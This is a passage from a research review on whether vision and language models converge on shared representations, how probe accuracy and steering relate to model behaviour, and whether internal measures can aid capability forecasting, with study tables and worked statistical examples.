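Shi and colleagues attribute the falling scores at least partly to the change in scale, because a larger collection moves the boundary of each item's neighbourhood inward. Koepke and colleagues argue that the fall isn't an artefact of the measure, because same-modality pairs show little of it. These claims are compatible, because a fixed $k$ makes the test stricter as the collection grows, and image-text pairs do much worse on the stricter test.

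The effect of model strength also depends on how large the neighbourhoods are relative to the collection. With a million items and $k = 10$, stronger language models no longer agreed more with the image model than weaker ones did. With $k = n/100$, the upward trend returned. The "local" convergence that Gröger and colleagues found after null calibration concerns fairly broad groups, because their neighbourhoods covered about 1% to 10% of the collection.

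### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models from the 2024 paper to predict each model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied the line to 36 newer models. They measured agreement for all the models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia items with $k = 10$, so this tests coarse agreement.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², 19 original models | R², 36 newer models |
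|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Text prediction | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

A negative R² means that the line predicts worse than simply guessing the newer models' average. Here is an example with three imaginary models:

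| New model | Agreement predicted by the line | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Q | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The line's squared errors add up to 0.0020. The actual scores average 0.16, and guessing 0.16 every time gives squared errors of only 0.0008, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0020}{0.0008} = -1.5$$

This is a demanding standard, because nobody could know the average before testing the new models. A negative R² also doesn't prove that agreement has stopped rising. If the actual scores were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, they would rise as fast as the line but start lower, and R² would be −5. Koepke and colleagues therefore also looked at the scores themselves, and found that newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original 19, didn't agree more with DINOv2 than Llama-3-70B did.

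For three of the benchmarks, the line fitted even the original models poorly, so its failure on newer ones is unsurprising. The failure on ARC is more informative, since R² fell from 0.70 on the original models to −0.58 on the newer ones. The partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext did not carry over to a separate test on 25 recent models without instruction tuning or similar later training. There, R² was negative on all six benchmarks, though only slightly for these two (−0.23 and −0.27). Later training therefore can't fully explain why the trend fails to continue.

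Koepke and colleagues saw the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they used, but they didn't pair newer language models with newer image models. Limits in what the image model has learned could therefore limit its agreement with any language model. The newest language models in the study, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

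Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that poor captions were hiding the trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, they compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer image model, on several sets of captioned pictures. On the Wikipedia set, which has short, noisy captions, the language models' agreement with DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with their MMLU scores. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, careful human descriptions, and still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than caption length.

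ARC scores correlated even more strongly with agreement on DOCCI (0.73), but GSM8K scores did not correlate significantly with it. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement with image models is related more to world knowledge than to mathematical reasoning.

These results conflict with the failed extrapolation less than they seem to. The 21 models include the old and fairly weak BLOOMZ family, so the overall correlation could be positive even if agreement rises from the weakest models to the middling ones and then levels off. Having only 21 models also leaves the correlations quite uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and 0.04 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia set.

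Agreement may also depend on what a model is trained to do. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models trained to predict the representation of one piece of data from a related piece. A 109-million-parameter text model of this kind agreed more closely with image models than language models 660 times its size did. If agreement is levelling off among language models, next-token prediction could be the reason, and other training methods might increase agreement further.

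### How much agreement should we expect?

Even two good image models don't reach the maximum score of 1, so Koepke and colleagues judged scores such as 0.135 against a more realistic ceiling, the agreement between models of the same modality. They tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, with captions that Google's Gemini wrote at several lengths.

By CKA, image and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level that image models reach with each other. By RSA, they reached only 51% to 58%. The gap arises because CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions in which the activations vary most. It can be written as

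$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^\top v_j)^2, \qquad a_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_m \lambda_m^2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the first model's $i$-th principal component and $u_i$ lists the items' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. The second model's $b_j$ and $v_j$ have the same definitions. If one component has ten times the variance of another in both models, a match on it counts a hundred times as much. RSA ranks the distances between all pairs of items, and small components can decide the order of two nearly equal distances.

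In one pair of models, the top three components accounted for about 30% of the variance but 80% of CKA's weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only these three, RSA between the image model and the language model was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55, but lowered RSA between two models of the same modality by at most 0.02. Models of the same modality therefore agree on the smaller components, so these aren't just noise. Image and language models apparently share a rough structure but differ in the details.

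Results within single ImageNet classes, where only fine differences remain, fit this account less well. Image-text RSA there reached 77% to 85% of the image-image level, a higher share than for the whole collection. Image models may also agree less with each other within a class, which would lower the image-image level and so raise the share. Either way, the size of the gap depends on the image-image level as well as on how fine the test is.

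Longer captions increased image-text agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, and agreement stayed well below the ceiling. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. Missing information could still contribute to the gap, because Gemini generated all the captions, and any detail it fails to detect or can't describe will be missing at any length.

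Herbst and colleagues also compared separately trained image and language models with models trained specifically to match pictures with captions, and the separately trained models agree surprisingly well by comparison. The best pairs had mutual kNN scores above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a set of photographs with short human captions. CLIP's image and text representations scored slightly lower than those pairs, at 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI. A newer matching model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored 0.41 and 0.45, and models of the same modality scored about 0.5.

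### One picture, several captions

Mutual kNN assumes a one-to-one match between pictures and captions, but many captions would fit thousands of pictures. In the English Wikipedia data that Koepke and colleagues used, 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one picture, and 24.6% of pictures had more than one caption. Even after they removed duplicate pictures, the caption "coat of arms" appeared 2,716 times.

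If one caption has 12 different pictures, each picture's ten nearest neighbours will probably all come from the other 11. The language model sees the caption only once, so the caption's nearest neighbours must be captions of pictures outside this group. The two lists may then have nothing in common, which lowers the score even if both models represent the pictures and captions perfectly.

Koepke and colleagues tested this with a dataset that has up to 12 generated pictures per caption. As they added pictures, mutual kNN with $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they instead added captions for each picture, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA and RSA barely changed in either case. Koepke and colleagues treat the fall in mutual kNN as a limitation of the measure, so it isn't further evidence that image and language models disagree.

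However, having several captions per picture matters for the theory, because the argument that pictures and text lead to the same representation depends on a one-to-one match between them.

### Does convergence require agreement on details?

Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement on broad categories alone doesn't show that models are approaching a single representation, because models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to share those categories. The original claim offers some support for looking at finer detail too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, that larger image and language models measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, and this includes the distance between two very similar dogs. But models could become increasingly similar without ever agreeing on details.

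Two researchers also disagree about which evidence matters most. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that science should look for "the universals" and that he finds cases where models agree more compelling than cases where they may not. Efros, who has advised three of that paper's four authors, thinks the differences are more informative.

Isola has since co-written a paper that treats coarse agreement as useful in its own right. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, matched pictures with captions without using a single known pair:

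1. They sorted the image activations into 30 clusters and did the same with the text activations.
2. They paired up the clusters so that the similarities between cluster centres were as alike as possible on both sides, and repeated this with 30 random samples of the data.
3. They used the paired clusters to guess a caption for each picture.
4. They found the rotation that best moved the pictures onto their guessed captions, guessed again, and repeated.

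This method can work only if the two sets of activations already have a similar overall shape. On average over 21 pairs of models, 15.4% of captions ended up closer to a picture than its true caption did, compared with 50% for random matching. The method still worked when the pictures and captions came from different datasets, although the figure rose to 23.6%. With CLIP, which learned from 400 million known pairs, the figure was only 0.06%. The models therefore do share some structure, but it is much too coarse to pick out the right caption.

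Schnaus and colleagues accepted this limit and measured it directly. They found substantially more agreement between cluster centres than between items inside a cluster. Both comparisons used the same number of points, so the size of the collection can't explain the difference. Pairs of items with intermediate similarity contributed most to the agreement, while the exact similarities between very close items added little.

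*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a bolder claim in its subtitle, that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. An exact rotation would preserve every distance, so each item would have the same nearest neighbours in both models, however large the collection. An approximate rotation guarantees much less, because small errors can change the order of close neighbours.

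Even coarse agreement isn't universal. Schnaus and colleagues also tried their method on 14 pairs of data types or models from the sciences and language. It worked almost perfectly for two models of the forces between atoms, but did no better than chance on six pairs, including images of galaxies and their spectra.

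## Do probe accuracy and similarity track what a model can do?

Probe accuracy and similarity are only loosely related to what a model can do. Models with higher probe accuracy often do no better on the corresponding task, and models with very different internal structure can produce the same output. But changing activations along a probed direction sometimes changes a model's answers in the expected way, so models must use at least some of what probes decode.

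### Parse trees and grammatical judgements

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probe accuracy with behaviour in 32 publicly downloadable models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. For example, it links "keys" to "belong" in "The keys to the cabinet belong here".

The *structural probe* is a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words' activations match the number of links $d_{ij}$ between them in the tree:

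$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

The predicted parse is the minimum spanning tree of these distances, and the score is the share of the true links that appear in this tree. A second probe can only rotate the representations and then stretch them. A third probe predicts which word each word depends on.

For the behavioural test, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A typical pair would be the sentence above and the same sentence with "belongs". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then fitted a line across the 32 models:

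$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and stretching | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word depended on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² can be negative because it subtracts the improvement in fit that a useless predictor would bring by chance. None of the probes predicted accuracy significantly. Even if the first slope is accurate, a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links would get only 1.3 points more of the pairs right.

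When Agarwal and colleagues split BLiMP into 13 grammatical phenomena, they found a significant result for only one, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. The first two probes predicted accuracy on it with an adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36. The researchers distrust even this result because a control probe, trained to recover distances between GloVe word vectors, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, though those distances have nothing to do with sentence structure.

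### Could a narrow range of scores hide a link?

The models' structural-probe scores range only from roughly 0.65 to 0.80, and their overall BLiMP accuracy from 0.78 to 0.86, which makes any link hard to detect. The structural probe's fit corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

If probe scores in a more varied set of models had $u$ times the standard deviation, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the correlation $r$ would become

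$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (u^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

Doubling the spread would raise it from 0.28 to 0.51. The study also mixes model types that need different formulas to calculate a sentence's probability, which could add scatter unrelated to grammar.

A narrow range can't explain the results on individual sentences, though. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the most important link, such as the one between "keys" and "belong", and scores varied widely. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model disagreed (one was right and the other wrong) on about 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. For comparison, if each were right 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of sentences.

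One possible explanation is that models judge grammar without anything resembling a linguist's parse tree. Li and Kim's probes trained directly on grammaticality did improve with model size, so which property is probed may matter as much as the range of scores.

### Correct comparisons that models fail to express

In *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" They fitted a linear probe to the activation at the end of the question to predict which number was larger, and had the models answer the questions themselves after seeing one worked example. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the task. All figures are percentages correct.

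| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
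| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Llama-2-7B had the second-best probe, but its answers were almost exactly at chance accuracy. Both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always picked the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the example.

This test somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from many labelled comparisons while the models were given only one. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, fairly close to the probes' average of 96%. So most of the gap arose because the models had not learned to turn the information into an answer in this format.

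Across the seven models, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.45, but with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero. Yuchi and colleagues found a much stronger link when they averaged the probes from only the first three layers, although those probes were less accurate. They suggest that information has to be available early for later layers to use it.

To test whether better representations cause better answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models to reduce both the probe's error and the models' own error. This improved six of the seven models and raised average accuracy by another 3.2 points. The evidence for causation is only suggestive, because the probe's error also gave the models a second training signal about the same comparisons, and the researchers didn't edit activations while the models were answering.

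### Fine-tuning changes behaviour first

The gap can also appear after a model has learned to express something. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, for example six. They then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six.

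The other three soon fell from half of the models' output to nearly zero, but swapping one of them into the input still barely changed the activations. The models could also still use them as context for predicting the next token, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how training updates add up. With Adam, the standard training algorithm, each update moves a parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$. Updates that keep pointing the same way move it by $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random ones mostly cancel and move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a given distance therefore takes

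$$t_{\text{consistent}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

steps. A learning rate ten times lower should delay the change in behaviour tenfold and the loss of the representation a hundredfold. When they tried three learning rates, behaviour followed the first rule and representations the second, which suggests that the representations decay through accumulated noise.

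The same order of events occurred in a model trained on English and French. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, the model stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. Until then, it could write French again immediately when training on French resumed. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this lag between losing an ability and losing its representations appeared only in limited cases.

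By contrast, representations and behaviour developed together during the original training on the grammar. Probe scores may therefore track ability better among base models, which have not been fine-tuned, than among chat models, where the scores can reflect abilities the model no longer shows.

### Good predictions without the expected structure

A model can also perform very well without the structure researchers expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula to fit the predicted forces, they found a different, nonsensical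 law for each sample of solar systems.

An *inductive-bias probe* tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. Vafa and colleagues applied one to Othello. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labelled games and checked its predictions on other games. If the model generalises from the board, it should make the same prediction for two move sequences that lead to the same board ("respecting state") and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards ("distinguishing state"). Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

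| Model design | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained on games | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Training on games made all three designs worse at distinguishing boards, even though about 90% or more of the trained models' top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, the incorrect boards the models produced often still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

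This result is compatible with the linear probes that recovered over 99% of Othello squares, because the two methods measure different things. A linear probe trained on plenty of labels can find information that has little influence on the model. An inductive-bias probe tests what the model relies on when labels are scarce. Models that scored better on it also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs.

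*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but have different internal structure. One evolved in an online experiment in which people selected images they liked, and the other learned the finished picture by ordinary training. Single parameters in the evolved network could control meaningful features of the image, whereas the trained network split the same feature between unrelated parts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have this flaw too, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence about language models.

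Even tests of whether one network can use another's activations can mislead. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched the early layers of a network trained only on coloured squares to the later layers of one that recognised handwritten grey digits. They assigned each colour to a digit and trained only the layer joining the two networks. The combined network was 100% accurate on the coloured squares, while the original digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits.

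The joining layer only had to move ten clusters of activations to the positions the digit network used for its ten classes, and clusters of random noise worked too. In these tests, Smith and colleagues trained the joining layer on a different task from the digit network's own, but networks that relied on colour were also compatible with networks that relied on shape under the usual procedure. The low stitching penalties that Bansal and colleagues found therefore don't show that their networks used the same information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that the problem arises because stitching doesn't test which changes to an input each model ignores.

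### Changing the probed direction

Editing activations gives more direct evidence that a model uses what a probe decodes. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama-2 activations that predict the model's answers about birth years, populations and other quantities. When they moved the activation for the philosopher Karl Popper along a birth-year direction, the 13-billion-parameter model's answer changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968.

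They measured the effect as the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the answer. They also measured side effects on other properties, such as a change in elevation after an edit to population.

| Model | Average effect on the intended property | Average effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The edits were more specific in the larger model, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But the edits were often crude. One raised the stated population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

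*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* similarly reports that moving Llama-2-7B's activations along a curve that represents time changed the release years the model gave for songs, films and books. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), pushing activations towards larger numbers changed the model's answer as intended 73% of the time.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can change its answer, so researchers compare steering along a probed direction with equally strong steering along random ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions. Steering along a random direction had an effect of −0.8 points, which wasn't significant. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also includes the opposite test, deleting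 the probed direction as in amnesic probing.

Interventions can also show that an accurate probe points in the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted birth-year probes to Llama-2-7B with and without a ridge penalty. For a person born in, say, the 1920s, they then replaced the activation's component along the probe direction with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

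| Direction | R² on fitting data | R² on held-out people | Squared error after the swap, in decades² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | – | 13.7 |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 |

The first probe fits best but has no effect on the model. Its weight on each principal component of the activations shows why:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

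Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the component and birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance, $n$ is the number of people and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Suppose one component has a variance of 5 and a real covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001 that is pure noise. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 1, so the noisy component gets ten times the weight. With $\lambda/n = 1.25$, as in the ridge probe above, the weights become 0.08 and 0.00008.

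Testing on held-out people exposed the problem here, but held-out tests can miss it. In a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out error, yet swaps along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention rather than by prediction error.

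The best direction for reading a concept also tends to differ from the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. The two directions were separate in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Probes converted from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, although most of these comparisons were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. Two models may therefore be more similar in how a concept can be read from them than in how it affects their output.

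### When should internal scores and performance rise together?

For a question with two possible answers, suppose a model uses the decodable information on a share $q$ of questions and guesses on the rest. If the information is right with probability $p$, the model's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,p + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

Setting $p$ to each model's probe accuracy from the number comparisons gives a $q$ of only 2% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for Qwen3-8B. This difference in $q$ accounts for nearly all of the 19-point difference in their answers. Fine-tuning raised $q$ for Llama-2-7B to 92%, assuming it left $p$ unchanged.

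Probe accuracy should therefore track performance when $q$ is similar across models and $p$ still has room to improve. This is most likely for models from one family, at the same stage of training and with the same prompt.

The task must also require knowing the property in as much detail as the probe measures. Choosing a legal Othello move, for instance, doesn't require knowing the whole board. And the information has to be present in a layer early enough for later layers to use it, which researchers can check by editing that layer's activations.

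Similarity scores come with a partial guarantee. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA. If two models' representations are similar enough by this measure, one model should be able to use the other's with little loss on the task. The experiment with colours and digits shows that the reverse doesn't follow. The guarantee also covers only the layers and task that researchers stitch, so it gives no reason to expect similarity on picture captions to track a skill such as multi-step arithmetic.

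## Can internal measures serve as an independent axis for forecasting capabilities?

No published study appears to have tested whether probe accuracy or representational similarity improves forecasts of larger models beyond what compute, loss and benchmark scores already provide. The closest test used other internal measures, which added almost nothing. The evidence that internal signals can give early warning during training is better, but it comes mostly from very small models.

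### What a useful axis needs

A capability axis is a measured quantity along which forecasters order models to predict what they can do. Training compute is the most familiar one. To be worth adding, an internal measure should:

- change smoothly enough with scale for forecasters to extrapolate it
- add information to compute, loss and benchmark scores
- mean the same thing in different models
- move before the behaviour does

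Probe scores tend to rise with model size, but a typical model's score can match what the trend predicts for a model two to four times larger or smaller.

Comparability is a problem for many internal measures. *Effective rank*, for example, measures how many directions a model's activations make use of. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal component,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

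When activations vary equally in every direction, their effective rank equals their width. It would therefore be 4,096 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 for the largest, even though the variance is spread in the same way. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) pairs effective rank with a related measure that doesn't depend on width. Similarity scores have a different problem, because they depend on which reference model researchers choose.

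### The standard to beat

Forecasters already have an axis that works across model families and needs no access to activations. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), built it from the published benchmark scores of 77 base models in 21 families. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.
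2. Find the table's principal components, the combinations of benchmarks along which models differ most. Each model's scores on the first few components form a short list $S_m$.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a harder task from those scores:

$$E_m \approx \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

Here $E_m$ is model $m$'s error on the harder task (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers.

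The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so it works as a general capability score. Within each model family, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

Model families differ in how much they gain from compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises the general score by 0.52 in Llama-2 but by only 0.17 in Pythia. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert a model's capability into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. By their fitted lines for the first component, a Qwen1.5 model trained with $10^{23}$ operations scores 0.34, and a Llama-2 model would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match it.

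Ruan and colleagues tested the method on models they had left out of the fit. Using only models weaker than Llama-2-7B, they accurately predicted the later rise of several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps). Ten to twenty well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of the results.

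Forecasters now also use broader indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that language models with higher scores on this index made worse forecasts in some important cases, so a higher general score can accompany worse performance on a particular task. The paper also warns that the index varies with release date, architecture and post-training, so a correlation across model families can't show which of these factors is responsible.

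Other recent work changes what forecasters predict or how they estimate capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicts the best performance, instead of the average, attainable with a given amount of compute, partly because models trained with similar compute can differ greatly after further training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares principal components with latent factor models, a method from psychology that allows for errors specific to each benchmark. It notes that latent factor models ignore model scale and examines whether the two approaches work better together.

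*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies the same idea to six AI systems that tried to improve at physical tasks over repeated rounds. Ranking the systems by average public capability score gave the same order as ranking them by their best results after 17 rounds. For each pair of systems, a predictor fitted to the other four also correctly picked which of the two would reach a set level of performance first. But six systems is a very small sample, and many measures of general strength might have given the same order.

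### How much can an internal score add?

An internal score can correlate strongly with capability and still be almost useless to someone who knows the training compute. Suppose that an internal score $x$ and a capability $y$ each have a correlation of 0.90 with log compute $c$, and 0.85 with each other. The *partial correlation* measures how closely $x$ and $y$ are related after removing what a straight line in $c$ explains in both:

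$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.81}{0.19} \approx 0.21$$

Compute alone explains 81% of the variance in capability, and adding the internal score raises this to 81.8%. The typical forecasting error falls by about 2%.

With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.21 to 0.57, so the internal score could be worthless or quite valuable. Researchers would need about 176 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.21, and models from the same family aren't independent.

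Even if an internal score has a real partial correlation with a capability after controlling for compute, it might not add new information. Compute is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned, because some developers use better data or methods. Suppose that the internal score and the capability both depend on "effective compute", which adjusts for these differences, and have nothing else in common. If each has a correlation of 0.922 with effective compute, and log compute has a correlation of 0.976 with it, the result is the same three correlations as in the example. The partial correlation would then reflect better training, which benchmark scores may already reveal. A fair test therefore has to control for benchmark scores as well as compute.

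### Adding geometry to a forecast

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, come closest to measuring added value. They trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). They measured the geometry of each model's unembedding matrix and last-layer activations.

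To test each measure, they first predicted loss from model size, compute and token count, then added the measure and checked how much R² improved on models left out of the fit. They also calculated partial correlations that control for the training settings. These are their results for loss on text like the training data:

| Internal measure | Correlation with loss | Partial correlation | Added R² |
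|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| Average cosine similarity, unembedding | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.001 |
| Evenness of directions, unembedding | −0.24 | −0.28 | 0.029 |
| Effective rank, activations | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.009 |
| Average cosine similarity, activations | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.001 |

The effective rank of the activations had the strongest raw correlation but improved R² by less than 0.01. The most useful measure for forecasting improved R² by only 0.029, and it had the weakest raw correlation.

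Training settings explain much of the discrepancy. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank of the unembedding, but loss improved only up to a point, then worsened. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also raised effective rank, but the smallest models did best with a weak penalty. Someone comparing models from different developers could easily mistake the effects of these settings for differences in capability.

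The largest gain in any test was 0.071, from using the effective rank of the activations to help predict loss after fine-tuning on Python code. For fine-tuning on mathematical text, the same measure added 0.030. Pretraining loss was also an unreliable predictor of loss after fine-tuning, so internal measures may add more to forecasts of fine-tuning results than to forecasts of ordinary text prediction.

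The experiment is limited as evidence about probes. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test probe accuracy or similarity between models, and they predicted losses instead of success at tasks. Their baseline also left out benchmark scores, and their largest model has fewer parameters than all but the smallest models in most studies of how probe accuracy changes with model size.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) avoids differences in scale by comparing 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their random starting weights. Measures of how the copies' representations were organised after pretraining correlated with their scores on two language tasks after fine-tuning. Size, data and training objective can't explain these correlations, but the copies may still have differed in loss. With 25 models, only correlations above about 0.4 reach statistical significance. The comparison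 also can't show whether the same measures would rank models of different sizes.

### Predicting scores during training

A developer can also use activations to estimate benchmark scores while a model is still training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B. They had the model generate eight answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained predictors to estimate that share from the model's activations on the question alone, so the trained predictors need no generated answers.

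A linear probe predicting whether the model would usually answer correctly had an average AUROC of 0.581 over six benchmarks, no better than a predictor based on loss (0.580). A small transformer that read activations from every layer reached 0.789. A version trained at step 200,000 also worked on later checkpoints, scoring 0.751 on the final one compared with 0.764 on its own.

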